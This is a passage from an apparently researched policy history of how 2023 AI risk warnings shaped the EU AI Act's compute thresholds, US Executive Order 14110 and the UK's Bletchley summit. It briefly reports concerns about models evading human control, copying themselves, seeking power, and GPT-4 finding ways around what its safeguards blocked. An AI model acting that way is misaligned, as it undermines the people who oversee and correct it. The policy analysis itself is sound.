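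During this dispute, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive a few days later. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, used the episode against the three governments, telling Reuters it showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, suggested that the effort to keep ChatGPT out of the law might yet fail because of the crisis. But the French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, responded to Altman's dismissal by telling him and his team that they were welcome in France.

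At least one negotiator, Benifei, cited the OpenAI crisis, but he had already supported binding rules for months and used the crisis as an example. The Spanish presidency did not mention OpenAI when it explained its compromise to the other governments on 28 November. Nothing in the public record shows that the crisis changed any government's position.

### The Spanish draft and the December agreement

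In its compromise, the Council of the EU presidency kept binding rules but described the obligations as "very limited". It gave the three governments their codes by letting companies show that they complied through a code of practice, which the Commission would approve.

The final round began on 6 December. By the next day the negotiators had provisionally agreed on rules for general-purpose models, according to a Euractiv report summarised in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). They had changed several parts of the Spanish draft in nine days.

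| Subject | Spanish draft, 28 November | Agreed text, December |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation that creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Reach of the model | 10,000 registered business users in the EU created a presumption that it belonged in the tier | One of several criteria for the Commission to consider |
| Evaluating the model | A duty for every general-purpose model | A duty only in the systemic-risk tier |
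| Open-source models outside the tier | The presidency asked governments whether to exempt them | Exempt from most duties |

The lower threshold made the law stricter, but the other three changes made it looser. Under the November draft, a fairly small model with many business customers could have entered the tier automatically, and all makers of general-purpose models would have had to evaluate their models. The exemption for open-source models suited Mistral, which had released its first model under an open-source licence that September.

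### What Articles 51 and 55 require

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that crosses the compute threshold is only presumed to qualify, and its maker can argue that it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The capability standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it.

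Article 55 sets the tier's duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Most of these duties come from the Parliament's drafts. The Parliament had dropped incident reports before its June vote, but the Spanish presidency restored them. The negotiators considered compulsory outside checks in October but later dropped them. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the German law professor Hacker (2023) called the duties "fairly comprehensive and good" but thought that outsiders should take part in the testing.

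The definition of systemic risk is harder to apply. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread on a large scale to the products that other firms build on the model.

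Kutterer points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that these definitions are partly circular, since they define systemic risks as those specific to advanced models and advanced models as those presumed to pose systemic risks. Read literally, the definition of systemic risk might also exclude familiar dangers. Most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4, such as bias and disinformation, had already appeared with smaller models. One new risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards blocked.

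### The risks in the recital

The negotiators gave examples of systemic risk in one of the Act's non-binding recitals. The examples included major accidents, the disruption of whole sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The negotiators also listed risks that had attracted international attention: easier development of weapons, stronger cyberattacks, interference with physical systems, problems of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

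Problems of control match the warnings of 2023 most closely. The pause letter had raised the risk of losing control of civilisation, and Geoffrey Hinton had worried about systems that set their own sub-goals and seek power. Models that copy themselves are a related fear. As Kutterer notes, nobody had observed a model doing this at the time, so legislators were providing for a hypothetical danger. Gstrein and colleagues regard the final rules on general-purpose AI as a significant shift from reacting to technology towards anticipating it.

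Other items in the recital have a weaker connection to the warnings, or none. False content resembles the pause letter's concern about propaganda. The extinction statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but its signatories did not say that AI would help people make weapons. Discriminatory content was a main concern of the warnings' critics. The recital does not mention extinction.

The American executive order of 30 October is a closer source for several of these risks. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The negotiators referred to international attention, so the spring warnings may have reached the recital through other governments' texts. Specialists who had been writing about all these dangers may also have influenced the order and the recital independently.

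### From 10^26 to 10^25

The Parliament's working draft of April 2023 had mentioned training runs above "a very high threshold" without giving a number. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how to govern models that might have dangerous abilities. In a passage that Kutterer quotes, they wrote that "one simple approach" would be to cover every foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations. The American order also used 10^26. The Spanish presidency could have taken its figure from the paper, the order, or advisers who knew both.

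Kutterer writes that the negotiators debated thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would pass 10^21 in under two minutes but would need almost four months to reach 10^26.

Several experts wanted a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Bas proposed it in October as a starting point because seven existing models exceeded it, and warned that a lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would cover less risky models. Hacker favoured it because it would cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which he thought already posed systemic risks. The Future Society asked for stricter duties at that level than the negotiators were considering.

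| Threshold | Time for 10,000 such chips at full speed | Who proposed or adopted it | Models above it in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | About 28 hours | Bas, Hacker | Seven, by Bas's count |
| 10^25 | About 12 days | The negotiators, in December | GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others, according to Hacker |
| 10^26 | About 116 days | The Spanish presidency, in November | Probably none, according to Hacker |

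No published document seems to explain why the negotiators moved from 10^26 to 10^25. According to Kutterer, Commission material that is not public partly guided them. The European Commission has since said that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which explains why the law has a threshold but does little to explain the choice of 10^25 over 10^26.

A plausible reason for the lower threshold is that 10^26 would have left the tier almost empty. According to Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), Hacker told journalists on 7 December, during the talks, that 10^26 would probably miss GPT-4, Bard and Gemini, and that he had heard the figure might fall. The Spanish draft was also inconsistent. It defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the best model of 2023 had them by definition, yet the presumption would probably not have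 applied to it. A threshold of 10^25 removed most of this inconsistency.

The lower threshold may also have been part of a bargain. The same negotiators dropped the duty to evaluate ordinary models and the automatic test based on business users. The Parliament may have accepted fewer duties outside the tier in return for a tier that contained real products. The changes fit this explanation, but no participant has publicly confirmed it.

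The change shows little sign of the pause letter's influence. The letter's signatories wanted to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which probably would not have reached the Spanish threshold of 10^26. That threshold was closer to their request than the one the negotiators adopted, so negotiators who wanted to turn the letter into law would have had more reason to keep it.

The difference between the two thresholds mattered more as training budgets grew. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, associated the lower threshold with training runs costing more than about $10 million and the higher one with runs costing about $100 million. He guessed that Mistral's newest large model had already passed 10^25 and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. In April 2026,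 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed 10^25 within months.

### Von der Leyen's speech and the Commission

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech in September 2023. This is the most direct evidence that the spring's warnings had reached the leadership of an EU institution. The speech came shortly before negotiators began discussing a tier for very capable models, and the Commission later helped guide the compromise.

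However, she proposed a global framework for AI built on "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation", as the Carnegie Endowment recounts, and did not call for a tier based on computation. The Parliament had already voted for rules on foundation models by September, so the Commission would have had to negotiate about them whatever she said. The speech may have made Commission officials keener to keep strict rules for the largest models, but documents that might show this remain unpublished.

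Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's drafting of the original proposal, gives the alarm a larger role. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that he told the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025 that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". The article then mentions the pause letter and von der Leyen's speech. In his view, legislators should have dealt with general-purpose AI in a separate, more careful process, but they hurried because the terms of the Parliament and the Commission were about to end.

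Mazzini knew the process from the inside, but he thinks the law is bad, which gives him a reason to describe it as a product of panic. He is also more definite about ChatGPT than about the warnings. He says in TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act* that the chapter on general-purpose models "would never have existed" without ChatGPT. The article also links the pause letter and the American order to the idea of systemic risk, but in the reporter's words, not Mazzini's. In his slides, *EU AI Act*, Mazzini (2025) puts ChatGPT, the letter and the order on a timeline of the legislation but does not say what any of them caused.

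### Experts and the Digital Services Act

Researchers influenced the method more clearly than the exact number. They had developed a way to single out a few models before the negotiators needed one, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) set out a system of tiers on 27 September, three weeks before the press reported that negotiators were considering one. The dates alone do not prove that the negotiators copied it, since the organisation had worked on the subject for two years and others were making similar proposals. Kutterer credits AI governance researchers with introducing the idea of regulating capable models by their computation, but none of the expert proposals named here recommended 10^25.

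The AI Act's two tiers of duties for models came mainly from the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law that gives every online platform some basic duties and also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The negotiators planned for the two laws to overlap. Under the Spanish draft, a model built into a very large platform would normally satisfy the AI Act's corresponding duties if the platform complied with the Digital Services Act.

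They also borrowed from the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on dominant technology companies. That law lets a company contest its designation as a "gatekeeper", and Kutterer sees the same idea in the right to argue that a model poses no systemic risk. One of the law's tests for gatekeepers is 10,000 business users, the figure that reappeared in the Spanish draft.

Both laws predate the spring warnings, so the coverage cannot be the source of this structure, though it could have made the structure seem suitable for AI models. Kutterer thinks the shortage of time, the vigorous debate about existential risk, and the resemblance to the systemic risks of online platforms probably shaped the result. That seems a fair reading, because the debate about extreme risks would explain why legislators singled out the most capable models, and the platform law gave them a ready-made way to do it.

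### What the lobbying achieved

Large companies had far better access than their critics. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society groups, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In a report published before the negotiations ended, the organization argued that big technology firms had largely prevented the rules that foundation models needed, but the final text was more mixed.

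| What opponents wanted | What the negotiators agreed |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct instead of binding duties (France, Germany and Italy) | Binding duties, with codes of practice as one way to comply |
| Rules only for the most capable models (Microsoft) | The heaviest duties only for those models, but documentation and copyright duties for many others |
| No separate tier for advanced models (Google) | A separate tier |
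| No compulsory role for independent experts (Microsoft) | No requirement for outside testing |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft and Meta) | A public summary of the training content |

Lobbying therefore probably made the duties lighter and confined most of them to a few companies, but it does not easily explain the lower threshold of 10^25. Companies that feared the systemic-risk tier would have preferred 10^26, particularly Mistral, which expected to train larger models. Pressure from such companies might explain why the negotiators did not go down to 10^24, but no published account says so.

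### Why the opposition came months after the alarm

The strongest national opposition came in November, about half a year after the best-known warnings, partly because those warnings had not proposed specific requirements for any European company. A government could agree in May, at no cost to its own industry, that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The Parliament's text of June contained duties, so ministers could then ask which firms would have to pay for them.

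Mistral launched only in May, and Aleph Alpha received its large investment in the autumn. Excitement about ChatGPT had helped spread the warnings, but it also brought money to European developers, which gave their governments a reason to resist. Punctuated equilibrium theory allows for this, since wider attention can bring in opponents as well as supporters.

The governments' views may also have changed less than it appears. In 2022 they had put off a clash by leaving the details to the Commission. They had to settle the question in the trilogue, so some of the resistance that seemed to grow in November may have existed earlier and only become visible then.

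Several rules weakened as public interest faded, as a simple link between coverage and strictness would predict. But in December, when searches about existential risk had already fallen back, the negotiators made one rule stricter by lowering the compute threshold. By then the Parliament had adopted its position by a large majority, and the three governments could not remove rules for foundation models without either persuading its negotiators or risking the whole law. The friction that normally slows new policies made these rules hard to remove because they were already in the Parliament's text. Coverage could therefore have affected the outcome in December even though few people were still reading about extinction, but only to the extent that it had shaped the Parliament's position in the spring, when ChatGPT was probably the larger influence.

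## The US executive order and the company commitments before it

The White House could respond to the warnings of 2023 much faster than the EU because it did not need a vote in Congress. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, seven months after the pause letter. Most of the order extended policies that predated the letter. The main exception was section 4.2, which required companies to report on very large models and computing clusters. Its details probably came from national security specialists, one of whom had suggested tracking AI hardware two weeks before the letter.

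### From the Blueprint to the company commitments

The White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. It set out five principles for automated systems, including protection from discrimination and control over personal data, but had no legal force. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Congress had asked for it two years earlier.

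On 4 May, three days after Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. Biden joined them briefly. On 16 May Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. He said the amount of computation used in training was the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, though he would have preferred a test of dangerous abilities.

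On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The testing promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and there was no specific penalty for breaking them.

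The companies also agreed on risks to test for, including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias and discrimination. Most of these risks reappeared three months later in section 4.2 of the order.

### What section 4.2 required

Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry to supply what national defence needs. The Act also lets the president demand information from companies. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports.

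Companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model, or showed that they intended to, had to report:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, or parameters, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

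Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run of whether a model could make it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

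The order did not require companies to run these tests. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which requires some evaluations and fines companies that do not comply.

Biden also set thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The last column is based on the same chip as the earlier examples, one that performs a thousand trillion operations a second.

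| What companies had to report | Provisional threshold | Rough equivalent at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | 10,000 chips for 116 days |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | 10,000 chips for just under three hours |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with very fast connections | 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 chips |

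A cluster exactly at the limit would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

The order gives no reason for the lower biological threshold. The most likely reason is that models trained on DNA or protein sequences are much smaller than chatbots, so they would have fallen below the general threshold of 10^26 even if they could help someone design a pathogen. The general threshold was well above anything on the market and ten times the figure that EU negotiators chose that December.

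The order's legal basis was open to challenge. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden went beyond the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies of physical goods in a crisis, not to oversee a technology that might become dangerous. Mehra thinks Trump had already stretched the Act to keep meat-processing plants open, and Biden to speed up baby formula production. But the Act's wording on information is broad and leaves much to the president's discretion. No court ruled on the question before Trump rescinded the order.

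The choice of law may also explain why section 4.2 required only reports. A power to collect information does not obviously include a power to license models or stop their release, and Congress had not given the president the power to do either.

### Older policies in the rest of the order

Most of the eight principles in Biden's order had little to do with catastrophe. They covered issues such as competition, collective bargaining, discrimination in hiring and housing, privacy, and fraud. Biden mostly gave instructions to federal agencies on these issues. The reporting rule, by contrast, put duties directly on AI developers.

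| Part of the order | Earlier official step |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | The Blueprint, October 2022; an executive order on racial equity, February 2023 |
| Privacy | The Blueprint |
| Surveillance of workers | The Blueprint |
| Fraud | Existing consumer protection law |
| The government's own use of AI | A Trump executive order of December 2020 |
| Guidelines for testing AI | NIST's framework, January 2023 |
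| Foreign customers of American cloud companies | A Trump executive order of January 2021 |
| Reports on large models and clusters | None known before the spring of 2023 |

Officials added a new concern to an old policy in the rule on cloud companies. Trump's order of January 2021 dealt with foreign hackers who rented American computers. Biden kept its aim of identifying foreign customers and told the Commerce Department to propose a rule also requiring cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their computers to train a model that could help with cyberattacks. The provisional threshold was again 10^26 operations.

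The order gave a good deal of space to AI's existing harms, which is evidence against many critics' fear that talk of extinction would push those harms off the agenda. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that labour and civil rights groups had put heavy pressure on the White House to address them. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who had helped write the administration's AI principles, was more worried about the use of AI by the police and at the border, which he described as one of the government's biggest difficulties.

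### RAND and the reporting rule

The RAND Corporation, a non-profit that has researched American national security for 75 years, made the most detailed public proposals for the reporting rule. Its president, Jason Matheny, had held senior technology posts in Biden's White House until June 2022.

On 8 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the pause letter, Matheny told a Senate committee that the government should consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and what people used it for. His written testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), named three dangers: new cyberweapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons. *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (FCW, 2023) quotes him naming the same three in April, so the coverage in between had not changed his list.

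Matheny's proposal had become much more specific by 22 June, when he asked a House committee to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) suggested a reporting threshold for each. This seems to be the earliest public proposal to require reporting at 10^26 operations, about two weeks before *Frontier AI Regulation* used the same number. On 19 September his colleague Jeff Alstott, another former White House official, gave a Senate subcommittee a longer list of proposals. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) described a system trained with 10^26 operations as several times larger than any made before.

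| | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | The order, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Report those above 10^26 operations | Security duties, possibly above 10^26 operations | Report those above 10^26 operations |
| Separate figure for biological models | None | None | 10^23 operations |
| Clusters | Report those with more than 1,000 AI chips | Report and secure those with more than 10,000 advanced chips | Report those with the power of about 100,000 chips |
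| Size of model | More than 100 billion parameters | None | At least tens of billions of parameters |
| Safety tests | Before release | Independent assessment, with power to hold back unsafe models | Report the results of any tests |

The match on 10^26 is striking, as is the shared plan for reports on both hardware and models. But the figures for clusters are far apart, and neither witness proposed a separate figure for biological models, though Alstott spent much of his testimony on the danger of engineered pandemics.

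Ted Cruz, a political opponent of the order, made the fullest public accusation about RAND's role in a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting a few days before Biden signed the order. He also cited a December 2023 Politico report, which said that RAND's senior information scientist (the title Alstott used in his testimony) and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

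These accounts are easier to reconcile than Cruz suggested, since a long written draft can also be an initial recommendation. How much of RAND's wording survived matters more, but nobody has published the drafts.

Cruz went further and wrote, incorrectly, that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine the most powerful models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, but Biden gave officials no such power. Alstott also wanted developers to be required to secure their models, but section 4.2 only required them to report their security measures. Biden did act on the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the subject of Alstott's last two recommendations, but mainly through conditions on federal research funding.

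RAND very probably helped to shape section 4.2. Two of its senior people had recently worked in the White House and had argued in public for nearly the same rule, and RAND admitted making recommendations. But someone inside or outside the government considerably weakened their proposals.

### Open Philanthropy and its grants

Cruz and other critics also worried about who paid for this work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he used it for a research fund and a training programme in technology policy. The foundation wrote that it had been impressed by his earlier work. It gave RAND another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

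Cruz wrongly called the foundation the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The foundation's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic, and Matheny was one of the trustees who help oversee that company. Anthropic later announced that Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

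Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, including RAND. In his letter, Cruz pointed out that Matheny sat on Horizon's board, but he did not name any Horizon fellow who worked on the order.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes another route into government. While Matheny was in the White House, he recruited Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, under an arrangement that Congress created to bring academics into public service. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethical rule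 and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had hired AI experts in the same way. The newspaper's main example of Buchanan's influence is the restriction on chip exports to China, and it does not connect him with section 4.2 of the executive order.

The dates suggest that the grants to RAND did not buy the reporting rule. Matheny recommended tracking AI hardware in March, before the first grant, and the second came too late to pay for much of the drafting. The foundation more likely chose people who already held these views and gave them more staff and time to promote them. That is still influence, and opponents of the order could reasonably object to it. This explanation also fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

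The charge that the rule protected large AI companies is weaker, because a duty that begins at 10^26 operations falls on the few companies with the biggest budgets and exempts their smaller competitors.

### Biden's own concern

Biden's staff said he was worried about AI and wanted to act quickly. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, recalled him saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Boak and O'Brien report that Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. His science advisers and his cabinet each devoted two meetings to AI. On 26 October, a meeting to finish the order was scheduled for half an hour but lasted 70 minutes, although Biden was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas.

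Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". He cited fake pictures of Biden and his dog, bad poetry, and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden and Reed also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said the president "saw plenty more to worry about".

The story about the film explains little, though newspapers liked it. By the time the film reached cinemas in July, Matheny had proposed the reporting rule and the companies were about to make their commitments. The fake pictures and cloned voices are more informative, because Boak and O'Brien connect them to the order's provision on labelling AI-generated content. Biden also wanted to protect older people from callers who imitated a relative's voice. Neither concern leads to a reporting duty for models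 trained with 10^26 operations.

None of the aides in that article mentions the pause letter or the extinction statement. This is only weak evidence that the warnings did not matter, since aides tend to choose vivid anecdotes and would probably prefer to show a president who formed his own view. Reed was hardly a neutral witness either. Three months later he convened the council of senior officials overseeing work on the order, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

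### The timing, the catastrophic risks and the threshold

The surge of attention to AI very probably made the order come sooner. Before the spring of 2023 there was no public sign that Biden planned a large order on advanced AI, but by 21 July the White House had announced that it was preparing one. The British summit also gave officials a reason to finish by the end of October, because Harris was going to attend. It is much harder to tell how much the warnings added to the effect of ChatGPT. Biden reportedly wanted to move quickly because of the speed of the technology, the experience with social media, and the fakes he had seen for himself. All of these reasons would have existed without the pause letter.

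Concern about biological weapons and cyberattacks predated the coverage, as Matheny's testimony in March shows. Even the concern about self-replication had a source other than the famous warnings. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, it published an account of tests in which outside researchers checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The companies then included self-replication in their July commitments. Specialists and companies could therefore have got these dangers included in the order without press coverage.

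The warnings may still have made it easier to turn the list into a legal duty. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement, so it would have been hard for their companies to object in October to telling the government about their safety tests. Without the coverage, the order would probably still have mentioned catastrophic risks, but perhaps only as a subject for NIST to study. An effect on content is most plausible here in the American case, though no participant has publicly confirmed it.

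The order's compute threshold shows no sign of the coverage's influence. None of the best-known warnings included a specific number of operations. Altman suggested a compute threshold in May but gave no figure. Matheny supplied one in June, and specialists repeated it over the summer. A threshold above every existing model also suited the companies, which had just made promises that applied only to future models.

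The public record does not show who chose the Defense Production Act, where the biological threshold came from, or who set the limit for clusters so much higher than RAND had proposed. Biden's White House records are closed to freedom of information requests until January 2030, and confidential advice to the president can stay closed for seven years after that.

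## The UK's change of course and the Bletchley summit

The British government, whose summit gave Biden's officials a deadline, had decided against new AI laws only months earlier. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's ministers wanted existing regulators to apply a few broad principles, and they saw the latest AI models mainly as an economic opportunity. By November they had hosted an international summit on the dangers of those models and founded an institute to test them, but they had still proposed no law.

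The coverage spike probably helped make safety a higher priority. It cannot explain the whole change, because the government had announced the taskforce that became the institute before the pause letter. Sunak had also discussed existential threats with company heads before the extinction statement came out.

### The taskforce and the white paper, March 2023

The UK government (2023) announced the taskforce in its Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and defence policy. It published the review on 13 March (*PM announces major defence investment in launch of Integrated Review Refresh*, 2023), the day before OpenAI released GPT-4 and sixteen days before the pause letter became public. Ministers wrote that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown the potential of foundation models. They promised a group of government and industry experts to advance Britain's "sovereign capability"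 in such models, and put the plan in a chapter on gaining an advantage over other countries.

The government therefore gave two new products, not a warning, as its reason for the taskforce. Its advisers had wanted something similar even earlier. The AI Council, an expert committee, recalls in *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023) that it wrote a memo in December 2022 urging rapid action to build national capability in foundation models.

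The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK government, 2023), came out on 29 March, the day the pause letter became news, so officials had almost certainly finished it before the public debate began. Ministers set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, including safety, fairness and a way for people to contest decisions. They ruled out new legislation "initially" because they thought rigid rules would burden companies and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles later, when Parliament had time, but would drop that plan if the system worked without it.

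Officials had considered extreme risks. They wanted a central team to monitor dangers that no single regulator covered, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical AI that could match people at every kind of mental task. They noted that developers were working on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. They thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models specifically, but suggested that the government could monitor how much computation developers used in training, perhaps by legally requiring reports on models above a certain size. They asked the public whether measuring computation would be useful.

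This suggestion came almost three months before Jason Matheny of RAND asked a US House committee for reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. The British officials gave no figure, but they had put the basic idea of a compute-based reporting duty in an official document before the spring's famous warnings reached the public. American and European officials later adopted rules of this kind, but British ministers did not, even after they turned their attention to the most powerful models.

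The March white paper also shows that British officials knew about existential risk before the coverage, since it mentions the subject, though only as an example in a passage about monitoring. Any effect the coverage had was therefore on how much priority they gave it.

### From growth to safety, April to June 2023

| Date in 2023 | Step | Relative to the pause letter becoming public, 29 March | Relative to the extinction statement, 30 May |
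|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | First announcement of the taskforce | 16 days before | 11 weeks before |
| 29 March | White paper | Same day | Nearly nine weeks before |
| 24 April | £100 million for the taskforce | 26 days after | Five weeks before |
| 24 May | Sunak's meeting with company heads | Eight weeks after | Six days before |
| Early June | Announcement of the summit | About ten weeks after | About a week after |
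| 18 June | New chair and focus for the taskforce | Nearly 12 weeks after | 19 days after |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | Seven months after | Five months after |

In April ministers still talked mostly about growth. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Sunak said AI offered opportunities to expand the economy and "create better-paid jobs". The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. The government expected the first trials within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but largely because people and businesses would not adopt AI they did not trust. They did not mention the pause letter or the possibility of a catastrophe.

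A month later the emphasis had changed. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), their joint statement, records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It also described AI safety as an increasingly international task, as the G7 group of large democracies had agreed, and Britain as well placed to lead the discussion. But the government kept its existing policy and used the same statement to defend the white paper.

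All three company heads signed the extinction statement, but it came out six days after the meeting, so coverage of it cannot have prompted their discussion of existential threats. Its organisers may already have approached them, and they may have told Sunak what was coming, but that would have been private persuasion. The pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and Vice President Kamala Harris's meeting with company heads on 4 May all came early enough to have influenced Sunak's meeting. Harris's meeting also gave him an example to follow.

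Sunak announced the summit in early June, on the day he met Biden at the White House. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised that countries, companies and researchers would agree on measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. A reprint, Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), refers to a warning by dozens of leading experts the previous week, almost certainly the extinction statement.

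The reference is the most direct sign of the extinction statement in British policy. It suggests officials found the statement useful for explaining why the world needed a summit. It is weaker evidence that the statement led them to hold one, since a government usually needs more than a week to plan a global summit and coordinate the announcement with a visit to the American president. Sunak's interest in leading the international discussion was also public before the statement appeared.

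On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. He was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. The taskforce kept its £100 million, but the government made safety research before the summit a key focus (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safer. Sunak still mentioned economic growth, but now added that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to develop AI safely.

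Within eight weeks, the government had given an existing body a new main purpose. Ministers had created the taskforce to help Britain compete, so when they wanted to act on safety, they already had money, a team being set up and direct access to the prime minister. John Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts this sort of reuse. Coverage of the warnings cannot explain why the taskforce existed, but it may help explain why safety became its main work.

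### What the countries agreed at Bletchley

The UK government chose Bletchley Park, which it called a birthplace of computer science, to host the summit. In *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, it promised talks on safety "at the frontier of AI technology". On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU.

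*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) covers present harms and catastrophic harm in separate paragraphs.

| | Present harms | Frontier risks, including catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| What the signatories recognised | AI poses significant risks in daily life, and governments need to address human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and other issues | The most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of control |
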